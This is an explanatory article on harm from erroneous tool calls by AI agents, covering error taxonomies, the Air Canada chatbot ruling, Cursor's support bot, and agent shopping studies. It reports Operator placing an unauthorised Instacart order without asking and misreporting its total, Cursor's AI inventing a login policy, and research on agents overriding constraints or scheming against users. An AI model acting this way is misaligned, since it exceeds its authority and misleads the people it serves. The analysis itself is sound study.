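# Harm from erroneous tool calls by deployed AI agents

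## What a tool call is and how it can go wrong

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps and can change things outside the conversation. It might order groceries, refund a ticket or delete a file through tool calls, which are structured requests from the model that other software carries out. The agent's principal is the person or company it acts for. The deployer is whoever puts the agent to use and decides which tools and permissions it gets. An airline that runs its own customer-service agent is both principal and deployer. A tool call is erroneous when it does something the principal did not want or had not allowed, and no attacker caused it.

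The two best-known cases did little harm. An airline chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a discount fare, and a shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31. But agents now also work on company databases and live computer systems, where a wrong call can do far more damage. Whether systems that act do more damage than systems that only talk depends partly on what happens between the model's output and its effect.

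### How a model comes to act

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that this limits the harm it can do, because a person still has to read the output and act on it. An agent can act on its output without a person's involvement.

The developer starts by giving the model a list of tools. Each has a name, a description and a schema, which is a form setting out what information the tool needs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that "the model never runs anything on its own." Instead, the model writes a request that names a tool and fills in the form. A separate program runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then either requests another tool or writes its answer. This cycle is called the agent loop. The model has access to the form and the result, but not to the code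 that runs in between. Models control a desktop or a browser in the same way, so clicking a "Buy" button is also a tool call.

Suppose an airline pays back $50 per passenger for a long delay and $100 per passenger for a cancellation, with nothing due on its cheapest fare. (The airline is invented. The two rates come from a simulated one whose rules *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reprints, though there the customer gets a certificate and has to meet further conditions.) A customer writes that Tuesday's flight was four hours late, that two people were travelling, and that they would like their compensation. The airline's program sends this message to the model along with the airline's rules and the list of tools. The model first requests a look at the booking. The program fetches the record, which shows two passengers, a standard fare and a delay of four hours,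 and sends it back. The model then writes:

```
issue_refund(
    booking = "K7QX2M",
    amount  = 100,
    reason  = "Delay of 4 hours, 2 passengers at $50"
)
```

These lines are only text, and no money has moved yet. The airline's program reads them, matches them to its refund function and instructs the payment system to credit $100 to the card that paid for the tickets. The airline parts with the money when the program sends that instruction, even if the customer waits days to see it (five to seven business days at the simulated airline). The program then reports success to the model, which tells the customer that the refund is on its way. Any safeguard meant to stop a bad refund, such as a spending limit or a person's approval, must act after the model makes its request and before the program instructs the payment system.

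Only some tools carry this risk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated customer-service jobs for testing agents, gives its airline agent six tools that read the database and six that write to it. A mistaken read changes nothing by itself, but it can lead directly to a mistaken write.

### Five ways to get one refund wrong

ToolScan (2024), one of several studies that list tool-call errors, has seven types, as summarised in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026). In several of them the call has the wrong form because it names a function that does not exist, misnames an argument, or gives text where a number belongs. These calls tend to fail before they do harm, because the program cannot run them. Developers can also prevent many of these errors. For instance, the strict mode described in OpenAI's *Function calling* makes every call fit its schema. A well-formed call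 can still be wrong, and *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) finds that the main difficulty has shifted from syntax to meaning.

The agent may pick the wrong tool. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) defines this error as choosing an existing but unsuitable tool, often because the model has generated the wrong goal or misread what the tool is for. Our airline's agent might call `cancel_booking` instead of `issue_refund`, and the two passengers would lose their flight home. In tests from *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Gemini 2.0 Thinking refused more often than it named the wrong tool (24.56% against 8.02%), while Grok 4 did the reverse (3.72% against 24.07%). Both models are now old, but the trade-off is general, since an agent that hesitates less will sometimes act when it should have stopped.

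An agent can also choose the right tool but give it a wrong argument. For example, it might apply the cancellation rate to a delay and write 200 instead of 100. A schema doesn't catch this error, because both values are valid numbers. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) has a separate label for runs in which the agent used the correct tools in the correct order but wrote a wrong value, such as a wrong date or customer ID. *Beyond the Leaderboard* reports that in a test with unclear user instructions, models tended to make up plausible values for missing information when they should have asked for the real ones. One remedy is to give the model fewer arguments to fill in. OpenAI advises developers whose program already has the order number to leave it out of the refund tool's parameters and supply it in code.

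An agent can also do something nobody asked for. Suppose the customer only asked what a four-hour delay is worth, and the agent issued the refund and closed the claim. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) counts an action as aligned if it serves the user's own instruction, has no unauthorized or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as contributing to the task. The refund would fail this test, but an inefficient or failed step, such as looking up the booking twice, still counts as aligned if it was a genuine attempt.

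A rule may forbid an action that the customer asked for. If the two passengers had flown on the cheapest fare, the same call for the same $100 would break the airline's rules. Whether the refund software would block it depends on the software's design. According to the simulated airline's rules, the software does not check whether a cancellation is allowed, so the agent has to check before it calls. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, compared this airline with a simulated shop from the same test. The shop's tools contain 32 checks on what the agent submits, and once the agent has modified an order, the order's status changes and the tools reject further changes. Cao found gaps in both sets of written rules, but only the airline's gaps affected the results. Since the airline's rules were also more complicated, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from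 the missing checks.

The last error is the hardest to spot, because the call itself is correct. Suppose the agent pays a customer $100 for a delayed flight. The customer asked for the money and the rules allow it for a delay, but the flight was on time. The agent acted on a false belief, meaning only that its request rested on something untrue. It may have misread what a tool returned. *FAMA* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens, including overlooking a relevant entry and attaching one record's data to another. An agent could easily confuse the outbound and return flights in a booking when only one of them was late. The record itself may also have been wrong.

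### From the error to its cause

These five descriptions cover what an investigator would find in the airline's records, but not why it happened. An incident-analysis framework from 2025 divides the causes into three groups. System factors are whatever the developer or deployer built in, such as the training data, the standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors belong to the situation and include vague requests, faulty tools and false information. Cognitive errors are visible breakdowns in the agent's work, which the framework lists in the order the work proceeds: observation, understanding, decision and execution. Each new tool result starts the sequence again. The mental terms are labels for behaviour and don't imply a humanlike mind.

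The $200 refund, which should have been $100, could have come from any of four kinds of error. The agent may have missed the word "delayed" in the record, which is an error of observation. It may have read the word but treated a four-hour delay as equivalent to a cancellation, an error of understanding. It may have known both rates and chosen the higher one because the customer was angry, an error of decision. Or it may have worked out $100 correctly and then put 200 in the call, an error of execution. A badly written rule sheet (a system factor) or a customer who described the flight as "basically cancelled" (a contextual factor) could have contributed to any of these errors. Each case would need a different fix, but the airline's accounts would show the same $200 refund whatever the cause.

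The other four errors are easier to place on this chain, though none always belongs at the same stage. Choosing the wrong tool is usually an error of understanding. An unrequested refund is mostly an error of decision, often following a loosely worded request. A forbidden refund can also be an error of decision, if the agent put the customer's wish above the airline's rule, but the rule may instead have been missing from the text the model was given. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a conversation outgrows the amount of text a model can take in, the software condenses it and can lose an instruction such as "confirm before acting". A false belief is an error of observation or understanding if the record was right. If the record was wrong, the cause is contextual, and the agent may have done nothing wrong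 at any stage.

### The errant tool problem and its neighbours

Riedl and Desai, a computer scientist and a legal scholar at Georgia Tech, use the term "errant tool problem" for the danger that AI agents may exceed a user's wishes. The discount fare and the eggs are real examples they give. They trace the problem to incomplete instructions. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent should and should not do, so the agent has to fill the gaps and can do so badly. Human agents have the same problem, which the law handles through implied authority, the power to do what an agent reasonably understands the task to need. Riedl and Desai are fairly optimistic about ordinary commerce. They expect training to make models better at inferring what a user left out, and note that sellers' software and card companies can stop or reverse many bad purchases.

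Their definition fits a shopping agent better than it fits our airline. The airline's customer is the user, and a customer who receives $200 instead of $100 may not complain. The airline, which is the principal, bears the loss. A tool call can also be wrong without being excessive, as when the agent refunds $50 when $100 was due, which is less than anyone wanted.

Erroneous tool calls do not include false messages. If an agent tells a customer that $200 is on its way but never calls the refund tool, the message is false, but no money has moved. Barres and colleagues build this distinction into their test, where on each turn the agent either sends a message, which only adds to the conversation history, or calls a tool, which may change the database. A false message can still cause harm, but only if someone relies on it.

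Attacks are also a separate matter. If someone hides the sentence "refund this booking in full" in a document that the agent reads, and the agent obeys, the attacker caused the wrong refund. Li and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. They distinguish it from direct misuse, in which the user orders the harm. Riedl and Desai call direct misuse the bad tool problem. A customer who invents a delay to get $100 is also misusing the agent, even though the agent's call looks the same as an honest mistake. When a tool-related harm could be deliberate or accidental, Li and colleagues therefore classify it by root cause rather than by how the behaviour looks.

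### Mistake or disobedience?

After excluding harm caused by attackers, Li and colleagues also distinguish botched execution from goal misalignment. Execution is botched when the plan was reasonable but the call went wrong. Goal misalignment occurs when the agent gets the result it was told to get by overriding a limit it was supposed to respect. The difference is clear in principle, but it is often impossible to establish which of the two occurred in a real incident.

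It can be hard to tell whether an agent made a harmful tool call by mistake. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X for signs of AI systems working against their users' intentions or hiding what they did, and counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. They write that a coding agent that deletes files it was not asked to delete may be pursuing some other objective, or may have misunderstood or lost track of the instruction. They told their automated classifier to assume an ordinary error when in doubt, but still call the boundary between error and scheming "inherently blurred". Limited ability can also explain the more severe harms they found, including deleted databases and a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, though they expect this explanation to become less plausible as models improve.

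Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but these notes do not always reflect what produced the action, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise extra caution with incidents where the notes are the main evidence. Investigators can also question the model afterwards. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) took runs in which a model had broken ethical or safety limits in pursuit of a target, and had the same model judge them separately. GPT-5.5 rated 14 of its 17 bad runs unethical, and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview 22 of 23. (Claude Opus 4.7 had no bad runs to judge.) This is good evidence that these models could recognise most of the violations, but it does not show that they did so at the time. When judging, a model has the finished run in front of it and is asked about ethics, which is a different task from pursuing a target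 partway through a job.

Sometimes the rule itself is unclear. The simulated airline's agent may offer compensation for a delay "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation", which leaves unclear whether a customer who keeps the booking qualifies. In two tasks that depended on this wording, the agents consistently treated the change or cancellation as a condition and withheld the money, but the test's answer key required paying it. Across three models, one of twelve runs succeeded on the first task and none of twelve on the second. Cao considers both readings defensible, and counts seven of the 50 airline tasks as affected by gaps of this kind. The test's maintainers later revised it without changing the rules, and wrote opposite answers into two tasks that depended on the same clause.

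A good result can hide a policy violation. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study of web agents in which nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved a breach of the policy the agents had been given. To judge the $100 refund, an investigator would need the customer's message, the booking record, the airline's rules as the model received them, and the call itself. With these, the investigator can usually tell whether anyone asked for the refund, whether the amount was right and whether a clear rule prohibited it, but may still not know why the agent made the call.

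## The Air Canada fare and the difference between a statement and an action

Most of this evidence is public for the best-known case of a chatbot getting a fare rule wrong. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024 BCCRT 149), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, records what the customer wanted to know, what the chatbot answered and what the airline's rule was, but it doesn't record any tool call.

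### What the chatbot told Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. According to the chatbot's reply, which Moffatt saved as a screenshot, customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could still get the reduced rate if they sent in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

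The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the airline's site, where the policy, unlike the reply, excluded requests made after travel was complete. Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee put the discounted fare at about $380 each way (all sums are in Canadian dollars). The tribunal had no evidence that the employee said anything about claiming the discount afterwards. Relying on the chatbot, Moffatt paid the full $794.98 for the flight out on November 12 and $845.38 for the flight home on November 18.

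Moffatt applied for the discount on November 17, well within the 90 days and a day before the flight home. The decision does not discuss whether the journey was "completed" by then. The emails continued into February 2023, when Moffatt sent the screenshot and an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative pointed to the link and noted the problem so that the airline could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund but offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt said they had not accepted. Moffatt then claimed $880.

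### Why the airline lost

Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, decided the case on written evidence. Since Moffatt had not named a legal ground, Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. That tort requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, that its representation was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the representation negligently, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss.

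Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because of their relationship as business and customer. The airline had already conceded that the chatbot's words were misleading, but it argued that Moffatt should not have relied on them because the right answer was elsewhere on its site. Rivers replied that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. Rivers also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, which established the loss.

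The finding of negligence is the least explained part of the decision. Rivers held that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate", but the reasons that follow mostly explain why a customer need not double-check. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) regretted this in his commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Air Canada might have described how it built and tested the chatbot, and argued that the wrong answer was not the result of carelessness. It gave no such evidence, and it did not produce the contract terms that it said protected it. The ruling is therefore a poor guide to how much care would have been enough.

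The case is famous for another of Air Canada's arguments, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", though the decision does not quote the airline using that phrase. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", so the airline was as responsible for its replies as for a static page. The barrister Matthew Hoyle (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of private-law scholars, thought the airline would have lost even if the chatbot had been a legal person, because the airline gave it apparent authority to answer customers' questions by placing it on the site. Apparent authority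 is the power that outsiders can reasonably assume a representative has, based on how the company presents that representative.

Rivers awarded $650.88, the difference between the full and discounted fares, including taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The decision's component figures give a difference of $670.88, because it contains two $10 errors in the airline's favour, one in the total Moffatt paid and one in the first discounted fare. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), a review of how organisations respond to AI incidents, notes that Air Canada said it would comply.

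### What the chatbot did not do

Air Canada sold Moffatt two tickets at full price, and its staff later refused the discount. The airline gave away nothing that its policy forbade until the tribunal stepped in. Riedl and Desai are therefore wrong to say that "a chatbot authorized a lower airfare" than the policy allowed, which they give as an example of the errant tool problem. Many retellings make the same mistake. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) is more accurate in saying that the chatbot "took no action at all" and "only spoke". *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which sorts AI losses by the kind of insurance claim they could support, also describes the case more accurately. It classifies the case as a customer's reliance loss and traces the error to a gap inside the website, which had a correct policy but nothing tying the chatbot's answers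 to it.

There is also little reason to think a language model was involved. The decision does not identify the technology, and defines a chatbot only as an automated system that gives information in response to a user's input. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* suggests the chatbot may have matched keywords to prepared answers, in which case the mistake may have been an outdated script. Moffatt's conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, an airline spokesperson later said the company had developed the chatbot before generative AI was available. The tribunal heard no evidence about this, but nobody appears to have contradicted the spokesperson, and Sookman added a similar note to his commentary.

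The case is good evidence that a company can be liable for what its automated system tells customers. It is of very little use as evidence about AI agents, since it probably involved no language model and, as far as the decision shows, no tool.

### Statement and action

Unlike a false statement, which does harm only if someone relies on it, an action takes effect directly.

Researchers had drawn this distinction before companies deployed many agents. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) lists "directness of impact" among four characteristics that make a system more agentic, meaning the degree to which it affects the world without human intervention. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses the term "mediated environments" for settings where a system can affect the world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. Air Canada's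 chatbot worked in such a setting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction by the human's role. An assistant supports a decision that a person then carries out, while an agent takes the person's place within a set scope.

Directness is a matter of degree. If a chatbot recommends refunds and an employee approves hundreds of them a day without reading them, the recommendations work much like tool calls, even though a person formally approves each one. Whether harm comes through a statement or an action does not determine its size, since wrong advice about a medicine can kill and a wrong tool call can cost only a few cents. It does affect who bears the loss at first, how the error is discovered and what anyone can do about it afterwards.

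### Cursor's invented policy

A case from April 2025 tests the distinction on a newer system. Users of Cursor, Anysphere's AI coding assistant, were getting logged out when they switched between devices. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), published in Fortune, reported that when they wrote to customer support, a reply signed "Sam" called this "expected behavior" under a new login policy. One such email, quoted by eWeek, said Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature". There was no such policy, and Sam was an AI system. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised on Reddit for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was looking into a bug that logged users out.

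Sam's emails were statements. Sam did not log anyone out, change a subscription or write a rule into Cursor's software. The bug had caused the logouts, and the emails made a temporary fault look like a permanent restriction. Some users then reportedly chose to cancel their subscriptions, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* gives these cancellations as the outcome. It is unknown how many users cancelled because of the false policy. Goldman gives no number, and users may also have cancelled because of the logouts themselves or because the support bot had a human name.

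Moffatt lost money by believing the chatbot. The harm from a false statement may also fall back on the company that made it, as it did when Cursor lost customers because its users believed Sam.

The error surfaced within days because the answer annoyed people and they publicly shared their experiences. Truell could disown the policy in one post, but could not undo a cancellation. Each user who had left would have had to see the correction, believe it and come back.

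### If the chatbot could have paid

Suppose Air Canada's chatbot had been an AI agent with a refund tool and had acted on the same wrong rule. After Moffatt booked at full fare and submitted the form and the death certificate, the agent would have refunded about $670 to Moffatt's card. The refund would have been an erroneous tool call, because the airline had not allowed the payment.

A wrong refund would have left Moffatt better off and the airline out of pocket from the start, and the airline would have had to pursue Moffatt for the money. In the real case, the airline eventually had to pay nearly the same sum, but almost 15 months after Moffatt applied. Until then, Moffatt was out of pocket and had to pursue the airline. A passenger with less patience, or without a screenshot, might have given up and never recovered the money.

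The error would also be harder to notice. In the real case it came out because the airline refused to pay and Moffatt objected. A passenger who receives an unexpectedly generous refund has no reason to complain and may believe it was due. The airline would have to find the mistake itself, perhaps by checking a sample of refunds against its policy. Until it did, the agent would keep paying every bereaved passenger who asked. A hundred refunds of that size would cost the airline about $67,000.

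In the real case, a person had to approve the refund, and this review protected the company as a confirmation step should, by stopping a payment that the policy did not allow. It came too late to help Moffatt, who had spent the money months earlier. A check on the airline's payments does not stop a customer from acting on bad advice.

A false statement can also be harder to reverse than a mistaken action. If the agent had issued the refunds, the airline's records would show each recipient, date and amount. It could list every wrong payment and decide which to reclaim, though some customers would have spent the money and most airlines would be reluctant to bill bereaved customers. Goldman's article mentions a worse case for businesses, a wire transfer that the recipient refuses to return. After a false statement, a company can usually find the text but not trace its effects. Air Canada could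 have searched its chat transcripts for the 90-day answer, but they would not show who bought a ticket because of it.

An action can also hurt the customer. If the agent had cancelled Moffatt's flight home by mistake, Moffatt would have suffered first and would have found out at the airport at the latest. Who loses therefore depends on which tool the system called, not just on whether it acted.

### When words bind the company

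Some statements change a company's obligations as soon as it makes them. A promise, an offer or an acceptance can create a debt even if no money moves and no database changes. Sookman cites a 1972 American case in which a court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. The court reasoned that the company was responsible for the computer's output because a computer operates only on the information and directions that its human programmers supply.

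That reasoning fits a language model less well than it fits a program whose every output follows from a rule somebody wrote. In December 2025, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result in a case about a language model. A user had asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. The chatbot maintained that it was right, promised 100,000 yuan if it was not, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user did, for 9,999 yuan. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an account by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, gives the court's reasons for treating the promise as without legal effect. The court found that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot make a binding promise, and that there was no evidence the provider had used the chatbot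 to convey its own intention to pay. It also found that the user could not reasonably rely on such a promise because the output of these systems is so unpredictable.

The two rulings are closer than they look. Air Canada's chatbot was answering a question about the airline's own fares on its own site, and Moffatt spent money because of the answer. The Chinese provider ran a general service with prominent warnings that its answers might be wrong, and the user showed no actual loss. Neither ruling enforced a promise. Rivers based the award on negligence and reliance, though it left Moffatt in almost exactly the same position as a binding promise would have.

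Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that apparent authority should bind businesses more often to what their customer-service chatbots promise, because the business chose the chatbot and the customer cannot see its limits. Hinojosa's opening example is awkward for this argument. According to a Reddit post from February 2026, a customer of a small British shop spent an hour persuading its chatbot to offer an 80% discount, and the chatbot produced a coupon code, which the checkout rejected. The customer paid a deposit anyway, on an order worth thousands of pounds, and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. An hour of haggling is weak evidence of innocent reliance. Hoyle's argument requires only that a chatbot have authority to answer questions, which does not obviously include authority to set prices.

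The coupon shows how to tell a statement from an action in practice. It looked like an action, but the chatbot had only written text that looked like a code, and the shop's software had no record of it. If the chatbot had called a tool that created a discount, the checkout would have accepted the code and charged a fifth of the price. The owner could still have tried to cancel the sale, but only after noticing it.

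A binding promise falls between a statement and an action. The obligation may arise at once, as with an action, but the company still has time to dispute it before paying. Whatever the size of the debt, the promise involves a tool call only if the agent used a tool to make or deliver it. It often does, because agents usually need a tool to email outsiders. *Acting with AI* (2026) retells a New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent wrote to people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. Heyneman had authorised it to arrange access, but not to commit him to a major sponsorship payment.

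## Purchases and payments nobody approved

Under agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, what Heyneman's agent could agree to would depend on its authority. The difference between a wrong purchase and a right one is often whether the agent had authority to make it, because the tool call can look the same in both cases. Either way, the shop receives a valid order paid for with a real card.

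### Actual and implied authority

An agent's actual authority is its power to do what the principal has indicated it should do. In Riedl and Desai's example, you ask an assistant to send a document by overnight mail but don't name a delivery company. The assistant has to pick one, and the law counts that choice as authorised because actual authority includes implied authority.

Suppose you tell the assistant that the document must arrive by 10 a.m. and that they may spend up to $100. UPS charges $95 and the Postal Service $75. Riedl and Desai think choosing UPS would probably still be within the assistant's authority, since the price is under the limit and the mail has had problems lately. Implied authority therefore doesn't oblige an agent to take the cheapest option. But if the assistant spends $150, the extra $50 probably exceeds their authority, in which case they owe you that amount.

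Software has no money to pay that difference, and it faces no penalty that might make it more careful. The rest of the test works for AI agents much as it does for people. It depends on what the principal said and what else the task reasonably required.

### The $31 eggs

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 to US subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan. Operator used its own web browser, reading pages from screenshots and then clicking and typing. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Operator* (2025), lists ordering groceries as one of Operator's uses and Instacart, a grocery delivery service, as one of OpenAI's partners.

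The only detailed account of the egg purchase is The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), a column by Geoffrey Fowler, who was the customer. Fowler told Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs" available for delivery and gave it an address. Operator also needed his logins for grocery delivery services, and he did not think at the time about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

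Operator first found a dozen eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told Operator it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, Fowler's credit card app showed a purchase. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* dates the incident to February 7, 2025.

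The order came to $31.43. The eggs cost $13.19, delivery $7.99, service fees $4, priority handling $3, the tip $3 and the bag 25 cents. Instacart had priced everything correctly and filled a valid order from a logged-in account. Operator reported the purchase to Fowler afterwards but gave the total as $19.68. Fowler thought Instacart's checkout page had probably obscured some of the fees. That may partly explain the error, but no combination of the items on the bill adds up to $19.68.

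### Buying, choosing and asking

Operator went wrong in three separate ways, the most basic of which was buying anything at all. Finding a price does not require placing an order. Fowler had supplied an address, logged in to shops that deliver and allowed Operator to add eggs to an order, as a person would before buying. These steps did not imply permission to buy, because a delivered price depends on the address and Fowler had allowed the extra eggs only to check the price. The order was therefore outside both the wording of the request and Operator's implied authority, and it would have been just as unauthorised at $5.99.

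Operator had no authority to buy the eggs, a point Riedl and Desai pass over when they discuss the case. They imagine an agent sent to buy groceries, with implied authority to get them at the best cost. That agent would face a real difficulty during a bird flu outbreak, because it would have to weigh a high price against coming back without a staple food.

Operator also chose badly, though it is hard to say how badly. If Fowler had asked it to buy the eggs, its implied authority would have covered the delivery, service and bag fees, without which the eggs could not arrive, and arguably the tip. It would not have covered the priority fee, since Fowler had asked for cheap eggs and said nothing about speed. The courier's assistant could reasonably pay more for a reliable service, but the word "cheapest" gave Operator little discretion to do the same.

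The carton itself cost more than twice as much as Mercato's. But to meet Mercato's minimum, Fowler would have had to buy four cartons for $23.96, plus any delivery fee. That might have been better value only for someone who wanted 48 eggs. Fowler doesn't report what the cheapest delivered dozen would have cost.

Operator also made the purchase without asking, although OpenAI had announced that it "should ask for approval" before finalising a significant action, such as submitting an order. OpenAI's other safeguards did not prevent the purchase. Operator was trained to hand over control when a user needed to enter payment details, but a saved card does not have to be entered. It also required close supervision on particularly sensitive sites, such as email and banking, but evidently not on Instacart, where it kept working after Fowler left.

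OpenAI's descriptions suggest that Operator failed to ask for approval, rather than that it "actively broke out of safety guardrails", as Fowler writes. It seems that OpenAI had trained the model to ask, but that nothing in the payment process blocked a purchase if the model did not. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which implies that other actions had also gone through without approval. OpenAI also said it had begun to introduce stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests.

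A confirmation request might have misled Fowler anyway, if it had given the same incorrect total, $19.68, as Operator's later report. Operator had made a similar mistake when Fowler asked it to look for a cheaper internet plan. It missed a minus sign and reported a plan at $13 a month, when the page was offering one for $13 less than Fowler's current $68. Fowler found the price suspiciously low and checked the page. Fowler lost nothing because Operator had only reported the price.

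### What OpenAI's shopping agents must ask today

OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent too. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI still promises that its agent will ask before buying. According to its *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the agent asks for confirmation in the chat before it makes a payment, confirms a booking or does anything else that could be hard to reverse or create a financial commitment. Permission to visit a website is separate, so a user who has allowed a shop's site should still get a request before each purchase. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes the same rule for purchases in the desktop app.

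This is close to what OpenAI promised for Operator, and it still seems to depend on the model recognising when to ask. OpenAI now hides the user's password from the model. But once the user signs in to a shop, the session stays open for later tasks until it expires, so an agent can presumably still reach any card the shop has saved, as Operator did.

OpenAI's newest payment product has a stronger check. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a wallet that lets agents pay without access to the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. The wallet is available first through dots, OpenAI's personal agents. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) explains that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the payment with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. The model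 can't supply the user's fingerprint, so a purchase can't go through if the model fails to ask for approval. If Operator had needed such a wallet to pay Instacart, it could not have completed the order while Fowler was away from the computer.

The wallet does not protect a card that an agent can use through the user's account with a shop. It also has few users so far, because OpenAI has limited it to adult Pro subscribers in the US. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a feature called Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 and quickly moved away from it. The strict check may not last either. Steele reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more to their agents over time, and requiring a fingerprint for every purchase limits how much work an agent can save. Even a required approval step can fail if people stop reading what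 they approve.

### How well agents choose

An approval step can stop an agent from buying without permission, but it doesn't make the agent better at choosing products. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested only how agents choose products. They built ACES, a mock online shop in which they could change the prices, ratings, labels and layout. Each page showed eight listings for one kind of product, such as toothpaste, staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. The model received a screenshot and chose one product to buy.

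In one set of tests, the researchers gave the model an explicit instruction about budget, colour or brand that only one of the eight products met. They ran 50 trials for each instruction and product category, shuffling the products' positions each time. The newest models in the study (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash) almost never chose a wrong product.

The models did worse when a preference was obvious but unstated. In the price tests, the products were identical except that one was cheaper, and the instructions did not tell the model to look for the lowest price. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in more than 63% of trials and GPT-4o in more than 25%. A model choosing at random would miss it 87.5% of the time. GPT-4.1, a newer model, missed a slightly lower price in about 9% of trials. Mistakes were far less common when the discount was 10%.

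Some models also made mistakes when products differed only in rating. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it.

In agency law terms, these models respected written limits on their actual authority but were less reliable about what a shopper would take for granted, which is where implied authority matters. Paying 1% too much for toothpaste is a trivial loss but a clear error, because nothing else about the product could justify the higher price.

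The place of a product on the page also affected the choice. The researchers generated 500 random pages for each category and fitted a standard statistical model of choice to the results. It gives every product a score, U, that adds together the effects of its position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored", along with the general appeal of the product. The probability that the agent picks product j is then:

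```
P(j) = exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + ... + exp(U_8))
```

Claude Sonnet 4 would pick a product in the top row about 3.4 times as often as an identical one directly below it. The ratio is 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When two products differ only in position, the ratio of their probabilities of being picked is the exponential of the difference in their scores. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row added 1.224 to the score, and exp(1.224) is about 3.4.

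Telling the models to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect. Strong position effects remained when the researchers replaced the screenshot with a ranked list of product data, so misreading the image cannot be the main cause. A user who asks for a good stapler does not want the agent to choose one for its place on the page, but would struggle to notice the bias because each purchase could look reasonable.

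ACES can reproduce Operator's poor choice, but not its unrequested order, because buying is part of the task. Its standard instructions ask the model to help someone "find a good" product and then select one to purchase. The shop also has no delivery charges, and such extras made up more than half of Fowler's bill.

The study's models date from 2024 and 2025. The newer releases made fewer errors, and today's models probably miss fewer small discounts. But an update can change a bias without removing it. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference switched from the bottom row to the top between its preview and its official release.

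### Lobstar Wilde's wrong amount

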